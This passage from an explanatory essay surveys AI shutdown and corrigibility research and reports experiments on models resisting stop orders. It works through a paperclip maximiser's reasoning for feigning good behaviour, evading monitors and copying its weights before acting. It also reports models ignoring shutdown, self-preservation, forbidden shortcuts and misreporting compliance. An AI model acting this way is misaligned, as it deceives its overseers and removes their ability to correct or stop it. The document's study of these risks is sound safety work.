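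In the earlier example, the maximiser did better by waiting a month, and the advantage of waiting can be larger over a longer period. Suppose a maximiser has a 1% chance of winning if it resists today and a 90% chance if it waits a year. As before, a win is worth 1,000,000 paperclips and a failed attempt leaves none.

- resist today: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 clips
- behave well for a year, then resist: 0.90 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 clips

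Waiting is worth 90 times as much to the maximiser, so in the meantime it should behave just as a harmless AI would. Since either kind of AI would behave perfectly for the year, someone who thought at the start that there was a 10% chance of the AI being a maximiser should still think so at the end.

Existing monitoring might catch an AI that deceives imperfectly. OpenAI uses an AI monitor to read its models' written reasoning and alert staff to dangerous behaviour. The company told Axios that the current version would have paged its security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic got less reassuring results when it tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Half of the attacks evaded the monitoring in all ten trials, and it caught only eight every time. These attacks were designed to test the system, so the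 figures don't show how often it would miss ordinary misbehaviour, but a maximiser would also design its attacks to evade monitoring.

An AI can make a treacherous turn without having lied. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that wants to make its sponsor happy and at first does so by being helpful and making money. Later it realises that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Similarly, a maximiser in charge of a stationery factory might run it well for years because that was the best way it knew to make paperclips. There would be no plot for a monitor to find until the maximiser thought of a better way.

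### What could make it act early

The calculation assumes that the maximiser will still be running next year with the same goal, but developers often retrain and replace their models. Let q be the probability that it can still make its attempt after a year. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × q of a win, which beats a 1% chance today whenever q is more than 0.01 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1%. A maximiser this weak would do better to wait even if it had a 98% chance of being replaced.

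The threat of replacement matters more as the maximiser's present chances improve:

| Chance of winning today | Waiting is better if the chance of still being able to try next year is above |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 45% | 50% |
| 80% | 89% |

Replacing models often would therefore do little to expose a maximiser while it was weak, but it could provoke one that already had a fair chance of winning into acting before its chances reached 90%. The pressure to act early mostly produces attempts with something like a 45% chance of success, when the operators would much rather face one with a 1% chance.

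The maximiser also has less reason to wait if a rival AI with a different goal might take control first. But if there is a 50% chance that its developers retrain it and, independently, a 50% chance that a rival gets there first, it still has a 25% chance of making its attempt. Waiting is then worth 225,000 clips, compared with 10,000 for acting today.

A better objection is that waiting might not make the AI stronger. Developers usually stop changing a language model's weights when they finish training it. The model may gain wider access to tools and computers over the following year, but next year's much cleverer system will usually be a different model. In that case, the original has reason to wait only if its successor is likely to share its goal.

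Bostrom considered an AI that expects its successor to share its goals. It might not mind being shut down, and it might even malfunction deliberately, so that the engineers who examined it would think they had learned something reassuring and trust their next design too much. An AI that expects its successor to have different goals lacks this reason to accept shutdown. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* discusses a point made by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, that an early AI with the wrong goals would have to secretly work out how to give its successor the same goals. Human developers haven't solved that problem for their own goals. If the AI can't solve it either, it may decide to flee while it can.

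This is probably the best reason to expect an early attempt, but it has to be very strong to outweigh the numbers above. If the maximiser gave its successor even a 2% chance of sharing its goal, and a 90% chance of winning if it did, waiting would be worth 18,000 clips. The argument is much stronger for an AI that already has a reasonable chance of escaping, or one that is nearly certain its successor will have a different goal.

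The maximiser might also be wrong about its own strength, and it can't easily find out, because seriously testing whether it could defeat its operators would reveal its plans. If it is too confident, it will act too soon and people will get a warning while the switch still works. Operators could add to its uncertainty by staging false opportunities to escape. If an escape seemed 90% likely to succeed, but the maximiser believed that half of such opportunities were traps, it would put its chance at 45% and might pass up a genuine one. People can't rely on such mistakes for long, since a more capable AI should be better at judging its chances and recognising traps.

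### How far a switch reaches

An off switch works best on an AI confined to one system, because the operators know where it is and few if any services depend on it. Cutting the power would stop even a superintelligence. The remaining danger is that people could go on using the answers it had already given them.

When an AI runs on known servers, its operators can still reach every copy. The shutdown is more expensive and involves more people, but it will work if they act before the weights are copied elsewhere. A switch is therefore a good defence against a clumsy or impatient system but a poor one against a patient maximiser, which would try to give the operators no reason to act until it had a copy somewhere else. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that containment may fail if an AI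 gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

Once copies of the AI are running on unknown machines, people can switch off only the ones they find. This may slow the AI or reduce its computing power, but it isn't enough on its own. A self-sufficient AI would have its own power supply and no human operators, so people would have to seize or destroy its equipment.

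## Could it be built to accept being switched off?

Boxes and off switches do not change a machine's goals, so its operators have to outwit something that may be working against them. Designers could instead try to build a machine whose goals give it no reason to resist. Researchers call such a machine corrigible, meaning it accepts or assists correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it.

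Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, give four criteria. A corrigible AI:

- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems

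The last criterion matters because a machine could stop politely when told to and still leave behind a hundred robots that ignore the button.

A paperclip maximiser has no reason to meet any of these criteria for long. Its programmers might try to force it to comply by subtracting points for lying, for blocking the button and for building machines without buttons. Soares and colleagues expect this to fail, because the machine could still make more paperclips by misleading people, so it would look for ways to influence them that the programmers' definition of lying didn't cover. They consider it a mistake to build a machine that runs such a search, even if its builders expect the search to find nothing.

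Most of their paper is about the shutdown problem, one small part of corrigibility. The problem is how to design a useful agent that stops when told to and does not interfere with the order to stop. They use the shutdown button as a toy model and don't expect anyone to attach it to a real machine. The simplest solutions fail even in this model.

### The price of stopping

Programmers could reward the machine for shutting down, but they would have to get the size of the reward right. Suppose a maximiser expects to make 1,000,000 paperclips if nobody presses its button, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will. With some effort it can cut that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Either way, the effort costs it 10,000 clips if it goes on running. If somebody does press the button, it shuts down and collects a reward, which it values like paperclips. Its expected totals are:

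| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely (10%) | Make a press likely (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | **891,000** | 99,000 |
| 1,000,000 | **1,000,000** | 991,000 | 999,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,091,000 | **1,899,000** |

A machine that gets no reward for being switched off will try to keep its off button from being pressed, while one that gets too large a reward will try to get somebody to press it. Soares and colleagues point out that if the second machine can't reach the button itself, it might do something terrible so that people would press it.

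In this example, the machine leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 977,500 and 1,002,500. The range narrows as interfering gets easier, and a cleverer machine would presumably find easier ways to interfere. The right reward also changes over time. If the machine finds a way to make 2,000,000 clips, a reward of 1,000,000 becomes much too small, and the machine has a reason to disable the button.

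### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, one of the authors of the 2015 paper, proposed a reward that adjusts itself, an approach known as utility indifference. Let N be the machine's score for its normal work and S its score for shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the machine gets N. If somebody does, it gets:

S + (the N it would expect without a press) − (the S it would expect after a press)

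On average the two S terms cancel, leaving the N the machine would have expected without a press. It therefore expects the same total either way and would not give up a single paperclip to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when somebody presses the button, because the correction is fixed by then and it can improve its score only by raising S.

A machine that is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button also has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing the software for 1,000 factory robots, and making them obey a shutdown order would mean producing one fewer paperclip. It would leave that feature out. The robots would keep running after a press, making S very low, but the correction would make up the whole difference, so only the extra paperclip would affect the machine's total.

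The machine also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, which can lead it to cause its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues give the example of a machine that will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build a small arm to press the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the machine's expected score without a press is 10, and the correction gives it 10 after a press as well. The machine therefore builds the arm, even though the coin still lands tails half the time and the machine is then switched off. A machine that couldn't build an arm might commit itself to doing damage whenever it got bad news, so that people would press the button.

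They thought the machine might avoid the coin-toss problem if it reasoned differently about what would have happened had nobody pressed the button. The robots are a harder problem, because the compensation that makes the machine indifferent to the button also makes it ignore the robots' missing off switch. Armstrong's own version avoids that failure but still makes the machine act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. There is also no good definition of shutting down for a machine with projects under way. If it is halfway through constructing a building, stopping all the cranes at once could hurt people nearby, but taking the building apart safely could mean running for several more days.

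### The off-switch game

Another approach is to give the machine an incentive to let humans switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is trying to do what is best for a human but is not sure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. The human knows U, but the robot knows only how probable each value is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

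Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that U is +10 and a 40% chance that it is −20. A rational human will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so the robot's options are worth:

- act at once: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −20) = −2
- switch itself off: 0
- wait: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

If the human is rational, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting or shutting down. A rational human allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of the larger of U and 0, written E[max(U,0)]. The larger of U and 0 is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least what the robot would get by acting and at least the 0 it would get by shutting down. If U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

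The robot values the switch because the human's decision gives it information. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

A robot that is certain of U gains nothing from waiting. If it knows that U is +10, it gets 10 by acting and 10 by waiting for a human who never makes mistakes. If the human wrongly switches it off one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9, and it should act without asking. A paperclip maximiser is just as certain of its goal. It also doesn't share the human's goal, so it learns no more about how to make paperclips from a person's decision to switch it off than it would from a lightning strike.

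Human error also weakens the incentive for a robot that is unsure. Keep the same two values of U, but suppose the human makes the wrong decision a fixed share of the time:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Error rate at which it stops waiting | What it does instead |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | switches itself off |
| 80% | 33% | acts without asking |
| 95% | 9.5% | acts without asking |
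| 99% | 2% | acts without asking |

The trend is worrying because a robot that keeps learning about people should become more confident, and people will still make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off even when they assumed that the human errs mostly when little is at stake. Sometimes the robot would be right not to defer. They give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the child should not have an off switch.

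Designers can't fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want isn't much use to them. In the game, the human is also the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable its switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

Soares and colleagues had already raised a more basic objection to relying on uncertainty. A robot can be unsure what people want but still be certain how to find out. Suppose its programmers tell it to maximise everybody's inner satisfaction, and it is unsure whether opiates or stimulants would do this better. It would try to learn which drug people prefer, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. For the off-switch game to work, the robot must also doubt its programmers' account of what it should be learning.

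### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, showed that the trouble isn't confined to machines that maximise a score. His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. If it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, it will reliably try to prevent one. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it will reliably try to cause one. The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

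- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and judges its actions by what it expects to follow.
- It does not mind tampering with the button in itself.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it does not care how probability is divided between them.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
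- If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B.

Most of these are hard to give up. An agent that couldn't think one step ahead, or didn't want better odds of getting what it preferred, would be useless for most work.

The theorem matters only if the agent has a preference about the button, and Thornley's second theorem shows why a useful agent usually will. Suppose an agent can discover anything from zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, which makes 36 ways to pair a short run with a long run. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer when two runs are equally long. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long run, it must then prefer three facts in a long run to three in a short one. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so at most six of the 36 pairs are ties. In each of the other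 30 or more, the agent has a reason to prefer one length to the other.

In the first theorem, the agent loses nothing by tampering with the button. A third theorem covers cases where tampering has a downside, which might deter the agent. It shows that an agent with any patience will sometimes accept a worse result now to influence the button later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up, and patience is also part of what makes an agent useful.

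### No preference about when to stop

Thornley intended the theorems as a guide to what designers should change. The second theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, which means that if it has no preference between two things, any small improvement to one will make it prefer that one. People's preferences aren't always complete. Somebody might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after chocolate chips are added to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

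In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents whose preferences have this kind of gap. Such an agent has preferences between runs that end at the same time, but never between a shorter run and a longer one, however good or bad either is. One of Thornley's examples is an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, but only when it compares runs of equal length.

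Suppose somebody will switch this agent off after either one day or ten, and it can spend some time jamming the button.

| | Chance of a one-day run | Clips in one day | Chance of a ten-day run | Clips in ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 100 | 50% | 1,000 |
| Jam the button | 10% | 90 | 90% | 990 |

An ordinary maximiser expects 550 clips if it leaves the button alone and 900 if it jams the button, so it jams it. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each length of time it might run. Jamming the button gives it fewer clips whether it runs for one day or ten, so it leaves the button alone. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, the agent will act as if it were certain that it couldn't affect its chance of being shut down at any moment.

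The proposal's great attraction is its simplicity. Thornley's agent only has to choose at random between runs of different lengths. Teaching a machine never to resist shutdown is harder, because what counts as resistance depends on what people want. Manipulating a user to avoid shutdown counts, for example, but avoiding it by doing good work doesn't. To train Thornley's agent, developers give it less reward when it keeps choosing the same length, and hide its earlier choices from it so that it can't just alternate. Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, tried this on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. According to Thorstad, the agents learned to choose almost evenly between the available lengths, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within each.

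Someone can sometimes lead an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of trades until it pays for something it could have had for free. Critics may worry that a clever agent might fill in the missing preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that it could instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but engineers only need to be able to train a machine to do it.

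A bigger problem is that the agent leaves the button alone only because interfering would mean fewer paperclips. If melting down the button gave it one extra paperclip however long the run, it would do so, because it ignores the effect on its chance of being shut down. Its designers would have to ensure that tampering with the button never gained it paperclips. The agent would also keep making paperclips, even when this harmed people, until somebody pressed the button.

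### Machines that want to be switched off

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making shutdown the machine's only final goal. Such a machine would switch itself off immediately if it could, so its makers would put obstacles in the way and offer to remove them in return for work. They might lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. Until the machine learned to hack, it would have to do what people asked to get them to shut it down. If it did learn, it would open the safe and switch itself off.

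This has an advantage over the designs above, because the machine's growing ability works in people's favour. Learning to hack makes a paperclip maximiser more dangerous, but a shutdown-seeking machine uses the skill to switch itself off. Shutdown is also much easier to define than human happiness, and a machine that has shut down can't keep gathering resources to make sure it has achieved its goal.

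The main objection is that if shutdown is rewarded too highly, the machine might threaten or harm people until they switched it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that its makers could then switch it off, learn from what happened and design the next version better. The makers might also shut a misbehaving machine down slowly, leaving it too little computing power to do more harm, so that honest work would be the quicker way to get switched off. This is a reasonable answer for a machine that produces disturbing pictures to annoy its owners, but it is much less reassuring if the machine could kill millions of people by carrying out its first threat.

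The machine might also misunderstand its goal. It might come to care about pressing the button and disable the wiring so that it could keep pressing it. If it regarded every copy of itself as part of itself, it might try to destroy the world to make sure none was left running.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) develops the idea as a backup for other safety methods. The machine's main goal is to shut down quickly and without disturbing the world, and its second goal is to do something useful if it can't. It runs inside two sandboxes, one within the other, with a shutdown button between them. The makers build the outer sandbox as strong as they can but keep the inner one weak enough that any dangerous ability would let the machine break out of it. For example, if they worry about the machine getting free access to the web, they can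 set up a website that shuts it down when it visits.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers following this plan would never create a dangerous AI, provided four things are true:

1. Every dangerous set of abilities has a weaker version that is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers build and finish testing a machine with abilities between those two levels before they build a dangerous one.
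3. That machine really does break out and press the button at once.
4. People then stop building stronger machines.

Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong and presents them mainly to show what could go wrong. The fourth may be the hardest to believe. A company whose expensive new model had just switched itself off would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, and after enough rounds it would no longer be weak. Even if the plan worked, a machine that took years to find its way out might leave people who had come to rely on it in serious trouble when it stopped.

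### Ranking safety above the task

A designer could also give the machine several goals and make sure that the task never outweighs the others. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five, in strict order:

1. Defer to people by proposing an action and waiting for approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that have large or irreversible effects.
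5. Do the task.

Nayebi first proves that if a machine can tamper with its own rewards, and some disasters score well by mistake, then no single running score covering everything can guarantee that a machine maximising it will meet the standards for shutdown set by Soares and colleagues. Separate goals can guarantee this if the gaps between their weights are large enough. Suppose deferring earns 1,000 points, acting without approval loses 1,000, and the task is always worth between −100 and 100. Leaving the middle three goals aside, the machine could gain at most 200 points on the task by ignoring people, and it would lose 2,000 for doing so.

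This works only because the task's value is limited. If the task were to make as many paperclips as possible, at one point each, 2,001 extra clips would be enough to make disobedience worthwhile. Larger weights would only raise the number of clips needed. An unlimited goal has to rank strictly below the other rules, so that no number of paperclips could make up for breaking one.

The proposal has an advantage over the off-switch game because the machine waits for approval even when it is confident and the human is unreliable. Its instructions also require every new machine it creates to inherit the same five goals, which utility indifference failed to ensure.

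In practice, developers would have to train the machine to recognise deference, truth and large effects, and training is never perfect. Nayebi proves a limit on how often small errors would lead to failure, but the limit weakens quickly as tasks get longer. If the machine's objective weights each step 1% less than the one before, the formula multiplies the error by about 170 over 100 steps and by about 2.3 million over 1,000. The proof therefore soon stops guaranteeing against failure, though the machine wouldn't necessarily fail. The old objection to penalties also applies, because a machine strongly driven to do its task would have a reason to find actions that its measure of "large effects" wrongly rated as small.

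### Do the theorems describe real machines?

Thorstad doubts that the problem is as hard as this makes it look. Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent does about a button when nobody has asked it to stop, but a request can change what the agent prefers. Thorstad compares this with a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up, but drops it when told to. An urgent order to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent that cared about avoiding disaster might then want to stop. An agent that respected people's wishes would also mind tampering with the button after such an order, so it would violate the theorem's third assumption.

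Thornley anticipated part of this reply. Developers could try to train an agent to dislike tampering, but they can't yet predict AI systems well enough to be confident that the dislike would be strong enough and cover every form of tampering. Thorstad answers that developers would need to train this dislike only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore people begging it to stop. An agent that doesn't always do what people want may still be far from willing to do that.

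Thorstad makes a similar objection to *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023). Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent that meets a situation unlike anything in its training and can either shut down or carry on. For any set of goals that would lead it to shut down, they swap two of the rewards to produce another set that would lead it to carry on, provided it cares enough about the future. Both sets fit the training equally well. If both are equally likely, and there are many ways to carry on, the agent will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal does not need to be taught separately not to steal albino snakes, and today's AI models also apply what they have learned to new cases.

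Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show that an ordinary AI model would resist an emergency shutdown. Whether today's models do has to be tested by experiment. But the theorems do apply to a paperclip maximiser, so developers who think there is even a small chance of building something like one have a reason to want a design that accepts shutdown even if the AI lacks good values.

That protection may make an agent less useful. Thorstad gives an example from the grid experiments in which a run lasts two steps, but the agent can add three more by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses it and has time to collect both coins. An agent trained on Thornley's plan chooses at random whether to press it, so it often stops early with only one. It would do so just as often if the extra time were worth a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. The other designs have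 drawbacks too. A robot that waits for approval is slow, and a shutdown-seeking machine may spend its time trying to get switched off instead of working. If safer machines do less work, some companies will build less safe ones.

### Before the machine can resist

None of these designs would help against a paperclip maximiser that was already running and able to defend itself, because it would resist reprogramming as well as shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson admit that even a shutdown-seeking machine might resist losing its goal.

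Developers would therefore have to install the design during training, before the agent was clever enough to fake a willingness to be switched off and while they could still correct their mistakes. They might not know whether they had succeeded. Thornley lists four things that can go wrong. The developers may reward the wrong behaviour. The agent may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards. Nobody can reliably check what it has learned. And it may begin to work against its developers partway through training, and could then behave exactly like a corrigible machine until they released it.

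## Do today's AI systems stop when told to?

Developers can't reliably check what goals a model has learned, but they can tell it to stop and see what it does. In one set of 63,000 tests in 2026, current models failed to stop about 2% of the time. Other experiments have found failure rates from zero to 95%, depending on the model, the wording of the order and the work it interrupted.

### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

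Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models from 2025 a list of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad, who in mid-2026 called this the most comprehensive study of its kind, reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

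Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to finish a task and had given them no reason to think a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown cut resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the instruction applied even if shutdown interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

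Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies why models behave as they do, ran a similar experiment. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, used a stricter standard, under which a model complied only if it immediately asked for the next problem and so triggered the shutdown. Even a harmless step, such as submitting its answers early, counted as a failure. They ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

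| Instructions | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Put shutdown before everything else, and ask for the next problem to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Solve the problems, with the shutdown order arriving only afterwards | 100% |

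The clearer instructions also removed all resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 samples. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million shutdowns. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that more runs might produce some failures, and don't claim that their wording would work in other settings.

When Gemini failed to comply with a simple instruction to allow shutdown, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of those failures, it also suggested that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. One investigator compared this to an escape room, where a player who hears that picking up the key will end the game early may well assume that the announcement is part of the puzzle.

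### Orders that interrupt ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on programming work, a more ordinary situation than a maths test with a surprise shutdown. They took the record of an AI agent's work on a job, inserted an order to stop, and asked the model under test to continue from there. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to find out whether the order came from its authorised operator. The researchers blocked any further work it tried to do.

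They tested seven models on 150 tasks, with six different orders at ten points in each, which makes 63,000 tests. The orders ranged from "Stop now, please" to a notice that the budget was nearly spent. Models failed to comply in:

- 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software faults to repair
- 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of jobs done by typing commands
- 1.4% on SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with AI agents

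Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 8.5% there, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% in any setting.

Doubt about who had sent the order can't explain all the failures. On SWE-chat, 61% of them came after the model had checked the order's signature and received confirmation that it was genuine. Other failures look less serious. In about 18% of those on SWE-chat, the model accepted the order but chose "postpone" instead of "stop", and without these the failure rate would be nearer 1.1%. Each test also included only one order, so nobody knows how many models would have stopped after a second.

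### Orders that a model can't verify

Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks with no signature to check. Most models then ignored far more orders. In a separate test, the researchers hid a stop order in files and data that the models read while working, as an attacker might. A model should ignore an order like that, but several obeyed it. The Terminal-Bench results were:

| Model | Ignored a real order it could verify | Ignored a real order it couldn't verify | Obeyed a planted order |
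|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

The models that most readily obeyed their operators were also the easiest for an outsider to stop. If developers trained a model to obey anything that looked like a stop order, anyone who could insert one into a document the model read could halt its work. A hospital or power company couldn't safely rely on such a model.

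Signatures are a sensible answer, but the experiment doesn't show exactly how much they help. In the signed version, every order also came with a reminder that the model could check it, and the reminder alone may have made some models take the order more seriously. The researchers also tested planted orders only in the version without signatures.

### Confusion, unfinished work or self-preservation?

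Some failures were plainly misunderstandings. When a budget warning ended with an order to terminate immediately, Kimi replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In 39% of the failures on Terminal-Bench, the model explained that the order looked suspicious. Most of these failures were from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check that could have shown whether the order was genuine.

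Attachment to the task explains other failures. In 12% to 26% of failures, depending on the setting, the model said that the task took priority, and in another 5% to 14% it said that the work was nearly finished. Models were also most likely to stop when told that the team had cancelled the task. That order would end the model's run as surely as any other, but it left nothing to finish, so the result is hard to reconcile with a strong wish to keep running.

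The reasons given don't rule out a wish for self-preservation. On SWE-bench, the models gave no reason in 52% of the failures. Biyani and colleagues also had no category for self-preservation when they sorted the explanations, so any that mentioned it would probably have been counted as "other", which held 8% to 17% of the failures.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preservation more directly, with 142 scenarios in which an agent discovers that the right decision for its employer would lead to its own shutdown, replacement, retraining or loss of access. A simulated human then leaves the decision to the agent. The basic scenarios add pressures such as a severe, permanent loss for the agent and no review of its actions. Agents showed some self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 runs across 15 models. In 70% of the runs with self-preservation, the step the employer needed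 never happened.

Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had ignored at most 1.1% of the orders it could verify in Biyani's tests. A model that nearly always obeys direct orders may still decide in its own favour when people leave the choice to it. In 43% of the cases of self-preservation, the agent seemed from the conversation to have complied, but the record of its actions showed that it had not taken the step.

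The 26.4% includes some behaviour that many safety researchers would welcome. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the human, much as the robot in the off-switch game waits for a human to decide. Zhang and colleagues counted this as delay because the human had already delegated the decision, though they acknowledge that it can be reasonable. Leaving these cases out would lower Haiku's rate to about 35%.

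The experiment does provide some evidence that an agent's own fate affects its behaviour. When the researchers replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, agents cited their own fate in 3% of runs, down from 10%, but still cited the task in 12%. In another comparison, agents were dishonest in 24% of runs when honest work would lead to their replacement, and in 5% when it would not.

Other comparisons are evidence against self-preservation as the motive. A coding agent resisted deleting itself and its memory in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. When a cost cut threatened either an agent or an ordinary software tool, agents were at least as protective of the tool (64% of runs) as of themselves (51%).

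When AI models resist a plain order to stop and researchers can explain why, the cause is mostly confusion or unfinished work. Self-preservation seems to be a separate cause in some models, mainly when the model would be permanently lost and the decision is left to it.

Attachment to a task is less reassuring than it may sound, because Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown for the same reason. One reader of the Google DeepMind study argued that a model that obeys clear instructions may still reason this way, but currently gives the instructions more weight. A reply in the same discussion distinguished a goal that a user gives a model for one job from a goal that the model carries from job to job. A user can add "but shutdown comes first" to the first kind. A paperclip maximiser has the second kind, so that instruction would not change its goal.

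### Models with one overriding goal

Few experiments have tested anything close to a paperclip goal. Yufei He and colleagues named a 2025 study after the paperclip maximiser, but Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, classify that study's benchmark as narrow. Other researchers have prompted models to care about one thing. Apollo Research found in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that statements such as "Your only goal is X" significantly influenced how deceptively GPT-5 behaved.

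A Google DeepMind team found that the risk of a model scheming to preserve itself fell to almost nothing when the prompt didn't stress its goal, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). The team also noted that businesses almost never write prompts that do. But a study from Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that models protected other models from shutdown even without such prompts.

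Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled of these experiments, although their tasks had an end point. They gave ten models seven tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. Some shortcuts meant taking another team's resources or avoiding a shutdown. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

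The rate rose most, from 1.9% to 17.6%, when the researchers made it impossible to finish by the official procedure. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models used it less if it didn't help with the job, so they took it partly because it was useful. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4.

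No number of paperclips made within the rules would complete a paperclip maximiser's goal, so it would always be like a model that can't finish its task by the official procedure. Even in that position, today's models avoided the shortcut in more than four out of five runs, which means they did not treat the task as the only thing that mattered.

### From a failed test to a catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, but sees little evidence that they would resist if continuing would lead to a catastrophe. In the maths experiment, a model that resisted did no significant harm. The experiment was also only one study of one task. Most of the resistance that survived explicit instructions came from Grok 4, which already had a reputation for unusual safety risks. The Google DeepMind team then removed the resistance in the models it tested by making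 the instructions clearer.

Later work has weakened two of these points. Several studies now cover many kinds of task, and the problem is not limited to one company. Grok 4.6 was among the most obedient models in Biyani's signed tests, while Qwen and DeepSeek did worst. In Zhang's scenarios, all 15 models showed some self-preservation when deciding whether to give up access or computing power.

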